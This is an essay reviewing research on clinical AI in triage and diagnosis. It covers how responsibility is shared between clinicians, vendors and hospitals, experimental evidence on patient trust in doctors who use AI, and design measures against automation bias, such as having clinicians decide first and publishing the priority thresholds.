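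The one-action group made better decisions than the others in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left the right action available. Giving people a second option made them feel more responsible but did not improve their decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add choices that do nothing except make people feel responsible. For example, a hospital could give nurses an "override" button that in practice never changes who is seen first. The nurses might then feel responsible for an order they couldn't change, and patients might blame them for it.

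### Should the clinician take all the responsibility?

Companies that make clinical AI usually say that it only informs clinicians, who make the final decision. There is a reasonable argument for holding clinicians responsible on this basis. A doctor in charge of a patient has always had to weigh advice from colleagues, tests and textbooks, and to notice when some of it is wrong. On this view, a doctor who acts on bad advice remains responsible for the decision.

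Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, think it is unjust to hold a doctor responsible for the software's mistake when the doctor had no way to recognise it. A doctor can ask a colleague to explain their reasoning, but may not be able to do the same with software. The company selling the software claims it can find things doctors can't, yet doctors are told they must catch its mistakes. They are at fault whether they follow wrong advice or reject correct advice.

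Smith and colleagues give an example based on a real system, which hospitals never used. Researchers had trained it to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the system to decide whom to send home could have sent home patients who needed intensive care. A doctor should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but could still miss the mistake on a crowded ward in winter. Smith and colleagues would hold both the doctor and the company responsible.

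They argue that the company meets the usual conditions for responsibility too. It chose to sell the system. It may not have foreseen this particular mistake, but it could foresee that the system would sometimes be wrong and that busy doctors would sometimes fail to notice. A warning to check every result does not remove its responsibility, because the company knows that people can't check everything. Doctors may have less freedom than the company, because it is difficult to refuse to use a system that a national body has approved, the hospital has paid for and the patient wants.

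Who is held responsible matters even when the patient gets compensation. A hospital will often pay on its doctor's behalf, but a lawsuit can still damage the doctor's career and health. Smith and colleagues also point out that a company that never has to answer for mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

Their solution is for companies, clinicians and hospitals to share responsibility. They would agree in advance how to decide each one's share, and might pay into a common insurance fund. A doctor who followed an obviously dangerous recommendation from the software would still be responsible.

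Under this approach, it would be unfair to hold a triage nurse responsible for everything in a ranking. The nurse is responsible for failing to notice that the second patient's lips have turned blue, the company for a fault in the prediction, and the hospital for the threshold and for deciding that risk comes before pain. Smith and colleagues accept that the argument is weaker for software that doctors can understand. The parties also need a firm agreement beforehand on how to share responsibility. Without one, each could blame the others, leaving the kind of gap that Bleher and Braun warn about.

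### Sparing people a tragic choice

Most of these writers assume that a responsibility gap is bad, but Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which a person has two moral obligations, can't meet both, and still owes something to whoever loses out. For example, a doctor may be able to save a patient of 80 or a patient of 50, but not both. Even if she has good reasons for her choice, she may regret it for years.

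Danaher thinks people cope in three ways with choices that have no good answer. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which is comforting but false. They can honestly accept responsibility, though this is painful and may lead others to blame them. Or they can ask someone else to decide, which passes the distress on to that person, much as social media companies pay moderators to look at disturbing posts so that other people don't have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but people get the full benefit only if they don't then look for a human to blame.

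He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the competing moral claims into account. He also accepts that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. His definition of a tragic choice is broad enough to include leaving a woman with a broken wrist in pain while a nurse treats someone sicker. But few nurses would be haunted by that, so leaving the decision to a machine would spare them little distress. The argument is much stronger when there is one ventilator and two patients who will die without it.

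Even then, a hospital might not need AI. If the two patients have equal claims, it could toss a coin, which would spare the doctor the choice and treat both fairly. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often a good idea, and adds that computers can help to run large ones. But he thinks some choices, such as dividing a budget between hospitals, require weighing reasons, because the claims are not equal or there are too many considerations for a person to take in.

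This reply works for budgets, but it concedes a good deal about triage, which Danaher treats as a case where the claims are finely balanced. A machine has a clearer advantage over a coin when the patients differ. In the earlier ventilator example, the man of 70 was more likely to survive, but the woman of 35 had more years ahead of her. Unlike a coin, a machine could take account of both the odds and the ages, but only if someone had decided whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, or had let it learn an answer from past data. If a committee decides, its members take on some of the burden, though setting a rule for future patients is probably easier than choosing between two people in front of them.

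Danaher reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, that people can't get rid of responsibility by delegating. Managers who let a machine divide up a hospital's budget would be as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that deciding to delegate is different from making the choice. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field may have acted well, even if the arbitrator divides it badly. He also thinks nobody should be blamed for the outcome of a truly tragic choice, so people who delegate such a choice may have little responsibility for its outcome anyway.

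That seems right about blame, but responsibility involves more than blame. Suppose the woman gets the ventilator and the man dies. His widow may not want anyone punished, but she could reasonably ask whether his age counted against him. Danaher is willing to use systems that hide how they weigh such things, because making the weights explicit would bring back some of the burden. Such a system would spare the doctor that burden by leaving the widow without an answer.

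The hospital could spare the doctor without doing that. Danaher himself wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and suggests that insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm. If the hospital also published its rule and explained to the widow how the rule had applied to her husband, the doctor would not have to bear responsibility for the decision alone, and the widow could still dispute it with someone.

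## Does moral outsourcing lower public trust?

In experiments, people trust a doctor less when they learn the doctor uses AI. The drop is usually small, and in one German experiment it disappeared when the doctor judged the case before seeing the AI's suggestion. Researchers know much less about how AI affects trust in hospitals and governments, although two of the best-known scandals over automated decisions happened in government.

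### Trust in what?

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, while trustworthiness is deserving that reliance. A patient may trust a charming doctor who often makes mistakes, or distrust triage software that rarely makes any. Surveys and experiments with the public measure trust, not trustworthiness. The software's trustworthiness depends on its error rate, the value judgements behind its threshold and how carefully people check it, and patients seldom see any of these.

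People can also trust the software, the person using it and the institution behind it to different degrees. The woman with the broken wrist could distrust the software that ranked her second, trust the nurse who apologised for the wait, and have no confidence in the hospital that bought the software. Distrust of one can even increase trust in another, as when customers who suspect a company's managers of greed welcome software that monitors those managers. A finding that people dislike moral advice from AI therefore doesn't show that they would trust a nurse less for using it.

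Researchers also ask different questions. Some ask how trustworthy an adviser seems, others whether it should be allowed to decide, and others whether people would follow its advice. The answers can differ. For example, Landes and colleagues' participants rated an AI as less reliable than a human adviser but still moved towards its advice.

### Trust in the system

The best-known evidence of distrust, Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), predates ChatGPT. It reports nine studies of how people feel about machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants rated how permissible it was for a person or a machine to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. For life-and-death decisions on the road, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. This gap is very large, at 1.6 standard deviations. If you picked one person from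 each group at random, the one who had read about the human driver would give the higher rating about 87% of the time.

The aversion persisted even when the result was good. In one scenario, a child faced paralysis, and an operation could cure him but had a 5% chance of killing him. When participants read that the operation had succeeded, they still rated the decision to operate as less permissible if a computer had made it (2.71) than if a doctor had (3.43).

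A higher success rate made people more accepting of a computer's decisions only when they could compare it with a doctor. When the doctor and the computer each succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer to make the decision. When the computer's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Other participants read about only one decision-maker, and its success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. Patients in a waiting room usually can't make the comparison either, because nobody shows them how often the nurse and the software are right.

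Bigman and Gray mostly asked whether a machine should decide, rather than whether it should advise. But when they asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer.

The aversion is weaker for moral advice, but still present. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find a group hiding in a cellar. They then received identically worded advice from either a human or an AI adviser. Participants trusted the AI less and were less willing to rely on it in future. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice than for following the human's.

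That last result applies to the nurse as well as the software, and it seems to conflict with Feier and colleagues' finding that people were, if anything, more lenient towards those who had delegated to an algorithm. The difference may be due to the tasks, since people may think it reasonable to leave a logic puzzle to a machine but not a decision about a baby's life.

Trust also depended on what the adviser recommended. In dilemmas where someone has to kill one person as a means of saving others, participants trusted both human and AI advisers less if they recommended the killing. In dilemmas where the death was a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas away from several patients towards one, participants trusted advisers more if they recommended saving the greater number, mainly because participants agreed with that advice. After Myers and Everett controlled for agreement with the advice,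 participants in both kinds of dilemma placed more trust in advisers who opposed sacrificing anyone.

Triage software that ranks patients in a waiting room by risk also gives advice based on outcomes. Most patients would probably accept this, because making someone with a broken wrist wait is much closer to a side effect than to smothering a baby. They might distrust the software if it recommended taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival.

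People also gave AI less credit for advice they agreed with. Participants who agreed with an AI's advice still expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. Patients may therefore take longer to trust a hospital's software than a new doctor, even when they see both perform well.

### When people prefer the machine

People can be much more favourable towards AI when somebody else has already settled the moral question. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told people about companies that had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking that the business followed ethical rules. In one study, people were slightly keener to buy running shoes from a company whose factories an AI had checked (4.88 out of 7, against 4.53 for a human executive). In another, about a bank, the gap was larger (5.24 against 4.21).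 Participants tended to think the AI had fewer ulterior motives.

The human in these scenarios faced an obvious temptation, because participants read that the company paid its executives according to profit. The result may not apply to triage nurses, who gain nothing by letting one patient in before another. It might apply to health insurers, whose customers could prefer software to a doctor on the company's payroll. But an insurer that wanted to pay for fewer days of care could set the software's rules to approve fewer, so customers would be wrong to trust the software just because it has no greed of its own.

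The preference for AI also depends on how researchers ask. In the last study, 302 people compared AI and humans directly, using a slider to rate which would lead to more ethical outcomes, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules, which is not statistically different from an even split, and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People were more open to AI applying rules than setting them, but they did not prefer it to a human for either task.

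*Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (Schenk, 2025) describes a similar conflict in criminal justice. Fairness in court can mean applying the same rules to everyone, which a machine seems well suited to do, or understanding the defendant's feelings and circumstances. In a survey experiment with 793 students in Switzerland, both considerations affected how acceptable the students found an AI that decides cases. The AI's lack of empathy reduced acceptance most among students who placed the most value on contact and solidarity with others.

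Triage involves the same conflict. Patients may like the idea that software cannot favour a consultant's friend, but still want a person to notice that they are frightened.

Trust in a system can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. One is its manner, which a developer could change quickly without improving its advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research in which people tended to find a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In serious cases, they credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency.

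### Trust in the professional

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw adverts for fictional family doctors. Some adverts didn't mention AI, and others stated that the doctor used it for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 on average when the advert didn't mention AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it did, gaps of about 0.3 standard deviations. Someone who saw the plain advert would give a higher rating than someone who saw an AI advert roughly 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI.

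Much of the loss of trust seems to come from the use of AI in general, rather than from doctors letting it do their thinking. The doctor who used AI only for paperwork, which involves very little moral judgement, lost almost as much trust as the others, and the differences between the three kinds of use were not significant.

Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a larger penalty in a follow-up, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*. In this study, 1,030 Americans saw adverts for doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or promised never to use it. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. The difference between the adverts accounted for about 4% of the variation in warmth ratings, 5% in competence ratings and 7% in willingness to book. Participants would also travel less far, pay less and wait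 less long to see a doctor who used AI, and were more likely to want a second opinion. The doctor's age, gender and race made little difference to the penalty.

The comparison may exaggerate how much using AI puts people off, because a promise never to use it could itself attract them. Reis and colleagues suggest that patients may take AI use as a sign that the doctor is "outsourcing" clinical judgement. They did not test this explanation, which is close to the claim that moral outsourcing lowers trust.

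Two German experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing it. Participants imagined being patients in four eye consultations. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor assessed the images before or while looking at the AI's output. The table shows average trust in the doctor's decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. With no AI, the average was 5.17.

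| What the AI did | Doctor saw its output alongside the images | Doctor judged the images first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Trust fell below the level without AI only when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis before forming a view. The same kind of suggestion did not detectably lower trust when the doctor judged first. Consistent with this, many participants commented that they worried a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and several wanted the AI as a second opinion. They seem to have been concerned about something like automation bias.

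This is good evidence that people care who does the judging. But the gap between 4.87 and 5.17 is only 0.3 points, and all the averages were above the middle of the scale. Participants were about 25 on average, and Reis and colleagues found larger penalties among people under 45, so older patients might react less strongly. More importantly for moral outsourcing, the AI was diagnosing an eye problem, and none of these experiments told patients that software had decided whose needs came first.

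Research on personal tasks comes closer to ethical ones. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five studies, with 3,649 British participants, on how people see those who use AI to write such things as wedding vows, speeches and personal messages. It concludes that using AI for more social tasks may damage a person's reputation, because it is no substitute for putting effort into a relationship. A patient might feel the same about a doctor who let a chatbot write the letter breaking bad news, even if the letter was kinder than the doctor's own would have been. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who rely on AI tools at work are also judged more harshly.

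Patients who know their doctor may be more forgiving. In the focus groups reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and many took it as a sign of keeping up to date. People don't always predict their own reactions well, but these answers can be reconciled with the advert findings, because someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years has plenty of other evidence to go on, while someone looking at an advert has only a photograph and a sentence about AI. Emergency patients rarely know the nurse who triages them, so they are more like the people looking at adverts.

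### What patients know about it

Most of these findings concern people who have just learned that a doctor uses AI, but many real patients don't know that doctors use it. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a 2026 survey of 313 patients at a public hospital in San Francisco, found that 84% were familiar with commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of AI that helps diagnose disease and 40% of AI that predicts illness or death. Only 5% of invited patients took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest, so awareness among all patients may be lower.

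People are not especially hostile to AI when researchers ask about it in general. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025) cites an earlier survey of 1,183 people with chronic illnesses, in which half thought AI and wearable monitors in health care were beneficial and 11% thought them dangerous. Clinicians may expect more resistance than they would meet. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (2026), respondents without medical jobs were generally less worried than medical staff that AI triage would reduce patients' confidence in their care.

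A hospital could avoid the penalty for using AI by not mentioning it, but patients might find out. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people viewed openly disclosed AI use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. That research was about messages between people, and discovering that a hospital had kept quiet about its triage software could feel much worse. Patients who don't know about the software also can't ask how it ranked them, which is a loss even if they never find out.

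### Does a human in the loop restore trust?

Hospitals often reassure patients that a clinician remains involved, and this seems to work. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs, in which the visits' features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

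| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician is present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| The AI is as good as a general practitioner | Worse than one | 19.1 |
| The AI is better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| The US drug and device regulator has approved the AI | No approval | 11.1 |
| The local hospital has certified the AI | No certification | 7.8 |

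Ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed much the same pattern. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level of accuracy to better than a specialist's added about 13 points, so people valued having a clinician there more than that improvement. Accuracy may also matter less in a real clinic, where patients can't compare two systems side by side as Bracic's respondents did.

The description specified only whether a clinician was present during the visit, not whether the clinician would examine the rash, see the photograph or have time to disagree with the AI. Respondents presumably assumed that all of this would happen.

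Suppose two hospitals both promise that a doctor will review every AI diagnosis. In the first, doctors spend five minutes on each case and sometimes change the result. In the second, they approve each case in a second or two, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did with claims. The promise is technically true at both hospitals, so it gives patients the same reason to choose either. But only the first deserves the extra trust, because the second's review protects nobody. The second hospital's patients may even be worse off than if they had known that the AI was unsupervised, because they might then have asked for a second opinion.

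Respondents were also no less likely to choose an AI trained mainly on data from wealthy White men than one whose training they knew nothing about. Skin conditions can look different on darker skin, so the training data could matter a great deal for a rash. Perhaps respondents assumed that the other AI was just as bad. Either way, patients' choices are an unreliable test of whether a system treats everyone well.

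The German experiments tested whether it matters that a doctor visibly reaches a judgement before consulting the AI, which is more specific than whether a doctor is present. This is harder to fake than a signature, but a doctor could still abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer.

### Trust in the institution

People seem to use institutions to decide which systems to trust. In Bracic and colleagues' experiment, certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group, had as much effect as approval by the federal regulator. If trust can pass from an institution to its software, a software failure might also damage trust in the institution. Two government scandals are the usual examples.

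Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It could demand back a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which ruined many families. From 2013, a self-learning model helped choose which applications officials should check, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

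Deference to the system probably played some part. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand, but the model did not show them why it had picked a family, so a high score could easily have looked like evidence of guilt. But the ruinous demands came from policy. The authority read the law as all or nothing, and for years the country's highest administrative court agreed. Concealment then prolonged the harm. An internal lawyer warned in 2017 that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not act on this. Parents who asked for their files received blacked-out pages.

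Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, not AI, to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It took their yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme would treat them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The welfare agency would then demand money back, and the person had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government raised invalid debts against more than 400,000 people.

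The scheme had removed most of the checks that officials used to make, so this was mostly not a case of officials trusting a recommendation. The fault lay in the policy, which treated an average as proof. Government lawyers doubted in 2014, before the scheme began, that this was legal, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that it was "neither fair nor legal". The people who knew of the doubts did not tell those who were paying the debts.

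Both scandals are therefore poor evidence that deferring to a machine lowers trust in government. A citizen who lost faith in the Dutch tax authority might have been reacting to the discrimination, the cruel demands or the blacked-out files. The algorithm let the authority mistreat many people at once, but clerks applying the same rules would also have deserved distrust.

Neither case allows a clean comparison of trust before and after. The facts emerged over several years that overlapped with the pandemic and changes of government, so a national poll would mix the effects of all three. Following people who had received a false debt notice, alongside similar people who had not, would be more informative. A fall in trust would not necessarily be bad. These institutions had shown that they were less trustworthy than many people believed, so citizens who came to trust them less were correcting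 a mistake.

Bracic and colleagues cite recent research that found little trust in health systems to use AI responsibly and protect patients from harm. This finding describes trust at one time, so it can't show whether AI lowered it. Patients who already distrust a hospital would probably distrust its software too.

### From lost trust to worse care

Researchers often warn that if AI makes patients trust their doctors less, patients will ignore good advice or stay away. The claim that AI lowers trust has experimental support, but the predicted effects on patients' behavior have less.

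| Claimed link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mentioning AI lowers trust in an unfamiliar doctor | Experiments with fictional doctors |
| Trust falls because the AI suggests an answer before the doctor has judged | An experiment with imagined eye consultations |
| A clinician's presence makes people more willing to use medical AI | An experiment with imagined visits |
| Patients who trust their doctors more report better results from treatment | Correlation |
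| Handing an ethical judgement to AI lowers trust in the doctor | Asserted; the experiments with doctors involved diagnosis, treatment or paperwork |
| Distrust of AI will keep patients away from care | Asserted |
| Deference to automated systems lowered trust in the Dutch and Australian governments | Asserted; policy and concealment are at least as likely to be the cause |

The correlation in the fourth row comes from earlier research that Reis and colleagues cite. The causation could run in either direction, because patients who recover well have a reason to trust their doctor.

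Experiments have given mixed results on whether patients would follow advice from a doctor who uses AI. In 2025, participants shown adverts for doctors who either used AI or never did were clearly less willing to follow the AI user's treatment plan. In Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted the decision less were still about as willing to follow it as people whose doctor had used no AI. This may be because the eye patients had just heard that something was wrong, and someone who might lose their sight has a strong reason to accept treatment even from a doctor they doubt, while people choosing from adverts could pick another doctor.

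Emergency patients are more like the eye patients. The woman with the broken wrist may resent being ranked by software, but she is unlikely to leave without treatment. If AI triage deters anyone, it is more likely to be someone with vague chest pain who is already unsure about coming in. A study that recruits patients in the waiting room would miss people who stayed away.

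## How can people use AI advice and keep the judgement?

People can form their own view before they see AI advice, ask for predictions without a recommendation, or set the system's priorities themselves. Experiments on diagnosis suggest that deciding first takes a little longer and may reduce accuracy somewhat. Letting clinicians and patients set the priorities addresses moral outsourcing most directly, but there is much less evidence about it.

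### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools that slow people down before they accept AI advice. A reflection machine puts questions to the user, such as what else could explain the facts and what the system may have missed. A defeater is a built-in warning that gives the user a reason to doubt the output.

Suppose a nurse uses triage software that ranks a man with a fever ahead of a woman with a broken wrist. An "undercutting" defeater would cast doubt on the data, such as a warning that the man's pulse reading came from a loose sensor. A "rebutting" defeater would offer evidence for a different answer, such as the woman's pale, numb fingers, which can mean that the fracture is cutting off their blood supply. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias, because they give the nurse evidence on both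 sides to weigh.

Defeaters work best on questions of fact. A warning that the woman's pain is nine out of ten counts against the ranking only if pain ought to affect who goes first. A reflection machine can ask the nurse whether pain should matter. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people are less likely to defer to such a machine because it asks questions rather than giving answers. That is probably true, but a question can still steer people. Asking the nurse "Have you considered sepsis?" about a man with a fever suggests he might have it.

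There is little direct evidence for either tool. The closest test of a defeater is the traffic light described earlier, which improved physicians' reasoning. But the light only signalled doubt and gave no evidence for another diagnosis.

Both tools take time, so Jovchevski and colleagues don't recommend reflection machines for decisions that people must make within seconds. They also accept that too many defeaters could overwhelm users, and that answering a reflection machine could become a formality. For example, a nurse who sees the same question forty times a shift will soon learn to dismiss it quickly. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest varying the follow-up questions according to what the user writes.

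### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose long before modern AI. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

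Designs that force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did especially badly with participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

A more recent trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), compared the two orders directly. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. Some saw the AI's analysis first. The others wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, pasted them into the AI system, and could then revise them.

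| | Physician decided first | AI went first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 98% | 96% |
| Would use it in their daily job | 95% | 96% |

The physicians who decided first had averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. The three-point gap between the final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a ten-point gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the most practical part of the task, the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

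Deciding first may therefore lead to worse answers. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who stayed close to its answers would tend to do well. However, the researchers did not plant any errors in its advice. The trial provides some evidence of how much deciding first worsens answers when the advice is good, but little about how well it protects people when the advice is bad.

It took 57 seconds longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. A triage nurse would lose less time, since choosing a level from 1 to 5 is much quicker than writing three possible diagnoses. Satisfaction was high in both groups, although people who volunteer for a trial of AI probably like it more than most people do.

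The trial also revealed a problem with showing the AI the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had pasted them in first, even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard them. When the AI worked alone, the figure was 3%. A second opinion is less useful if it partly repeats the first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence, which can make the advice better or worse depending on what the clinician wrote. Hospitals could avoid this by storing the clinician's answer where the AI can't access it.

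Clinicians who decide first may still defer to the AI afterwards. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had already made a diagnosis moved strongly towards the AI's conclusions once they saw its evidence, though only five physicians worked in this order. Deferring is often sensible. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians who decided first scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI in 52 cases and lower in 12.

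Recording a first answer also lets a hospital see how often its nurses change their minds, which agreement rates alone don't show. It also means someone has considered the patients before the ranking appears. A nurse who has to choose a level for the woman with the broken wrist must at least decide what to make of her pain.

### Advice without a verdict

Software could also give the nurse information without recommending a decision. For example, it might show that the man has a 12% risk of deteriorating and that the woman's pain is eight out of ten. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis.

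In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested different ways of presenting AI advice by asking 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some radiologists had no AI advice, while others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| What the radiologist saw | How often the AI was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
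|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the top one; 80% for the list | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

Listing five possible diagnoses did not clearly help, but the study did not fully test advice without a recommendation. The AI ranked the five, so participants could still treat the top one as its recommendation. That top diagnosis was also right less often than the single diagnosis the other groups saw.

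Step-by-step reasoning helped most, which suggests that explanations can work. Part of the benefit may be due to the slightly more accurate diagnosis that came with it. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the text, the benefit fell to 4.6 points but remained significant.

In other experiments, explanations have made people more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* offers a possible reason for the difference, having found across five studies with 731 participants that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the image, but a nurse who reads that "risk of deterioration takes priority" has nothing like that to check it against. A fluent explanation may then simply make the ranking look better supported.

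A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians from nine US states. They judged three cases alone and then six with AI, which made potentially harmful predictions in three. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld some, and clinicians had to accept a statement that included "I should make an assessment on my own" before continuing. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

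For an ethical choice, conditional advice may be more useful than no advice. The software could recommend that the man go first if preventing deterioration matters most, and the woman if relieving severe pain does. The nurse would then choose between the two aims. This would take longer, and without a shared rule different nurses might choose differently, so two patients with the same injury could wait for very different times.

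### Setting the priorities in the open

A hospital can make the value judgement in advance and publish it. It should state what its settings imply as well as list the inputs, because the dispute over the UK's liver score showed that a list alone is not enough. For a 5% threshold, it could explain that it considers one missed deterioration as bad as nineteen unnecessary calls to a senior doctor. It could also show where typical patients would come in the queue, so that people can see the effects without following the mathematics.

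Clinicians and patients could set the threshold together. Suppose the hospital tests its software on the records of 1,000 past patients, 55 of whom deteriorated, and gives a panel these results:

| Threshold | Patients escalated | Unnecessary escalations | Deteriorations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 253 | 8 |
| 10% | 160 | 123 | 18 |
| 20% | 70 | 46 | 31 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% would catch 13 more deteriorations but cause 77 more unnecessary escalations, about six for each extra deterioration caught. Lowering it again to 5% would catch only 10 more and cause another 130 unnecessary escalations, or 13 for each. The doctors and patients on the panel can weigh this trade-off without understanding how the software works, because the doctors know what 130 extra calls would do to the night shift and the patients know what it is like to wait.

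*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes a similar division of labour in a general framework for handing tasks to AI. People can set strict tests and let the system work towards them when success is a matter of objective fact, but they need to specify the values and keep giving feedback when it is a matter of preference. The paper's example of a preference is the design of a logo, where a bad choice does less damage than in a hospital. Triage involves both kinds of question, so a hospital would have to separate them before applying the framework.

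Public rules have drawbacks too. Panels take time, and the patients who volunteer may not resemble those who arrive by ambulance. Some people might exaggerate their symptoms once they know which ones move them up the queue. A published rule may still be unfair, since a panel of mostly older patients could give too little weight to the young. The case for publishing rests mainly on accountability, because researchers have hardly tested whether publishing the rules makes nurses more willing to question a ranking.

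### What staff have to answer for

Even a good rule will sometimes be a poor fit for a patient, and then someone must be willing to override it. Staff may be reluctant to do so if they have to justify their decision when they override the rule but not when they follow it.

A hospital could require nurses to give reasons for accepting the software's recommendations as well as for rejecting them. If they had to write a reason for every patient, most would probably paste in the same sentence. It might be better to select one decision in twenty at random and ask the nurse to explain it, whether or not it followed the software. A nurse who sees 80 patients in a shift would explain about four decisions, and could not avoid this by agreeing with the software.

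In earlier experiments that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, people made fewer mistakes with an automated system when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task. By the same reasoning, a hospital that holds nurses accountable for speed should not expect them to check rankings more carefully.

Staff also need protection when they override a recommendation for a good reason and turn out to be wrong. But the protection shouldn't cover every override. A hospital would need to check whether its nurses treated some groups of patients more harshly when they overrode recommendations, as some American judges did with defendants.

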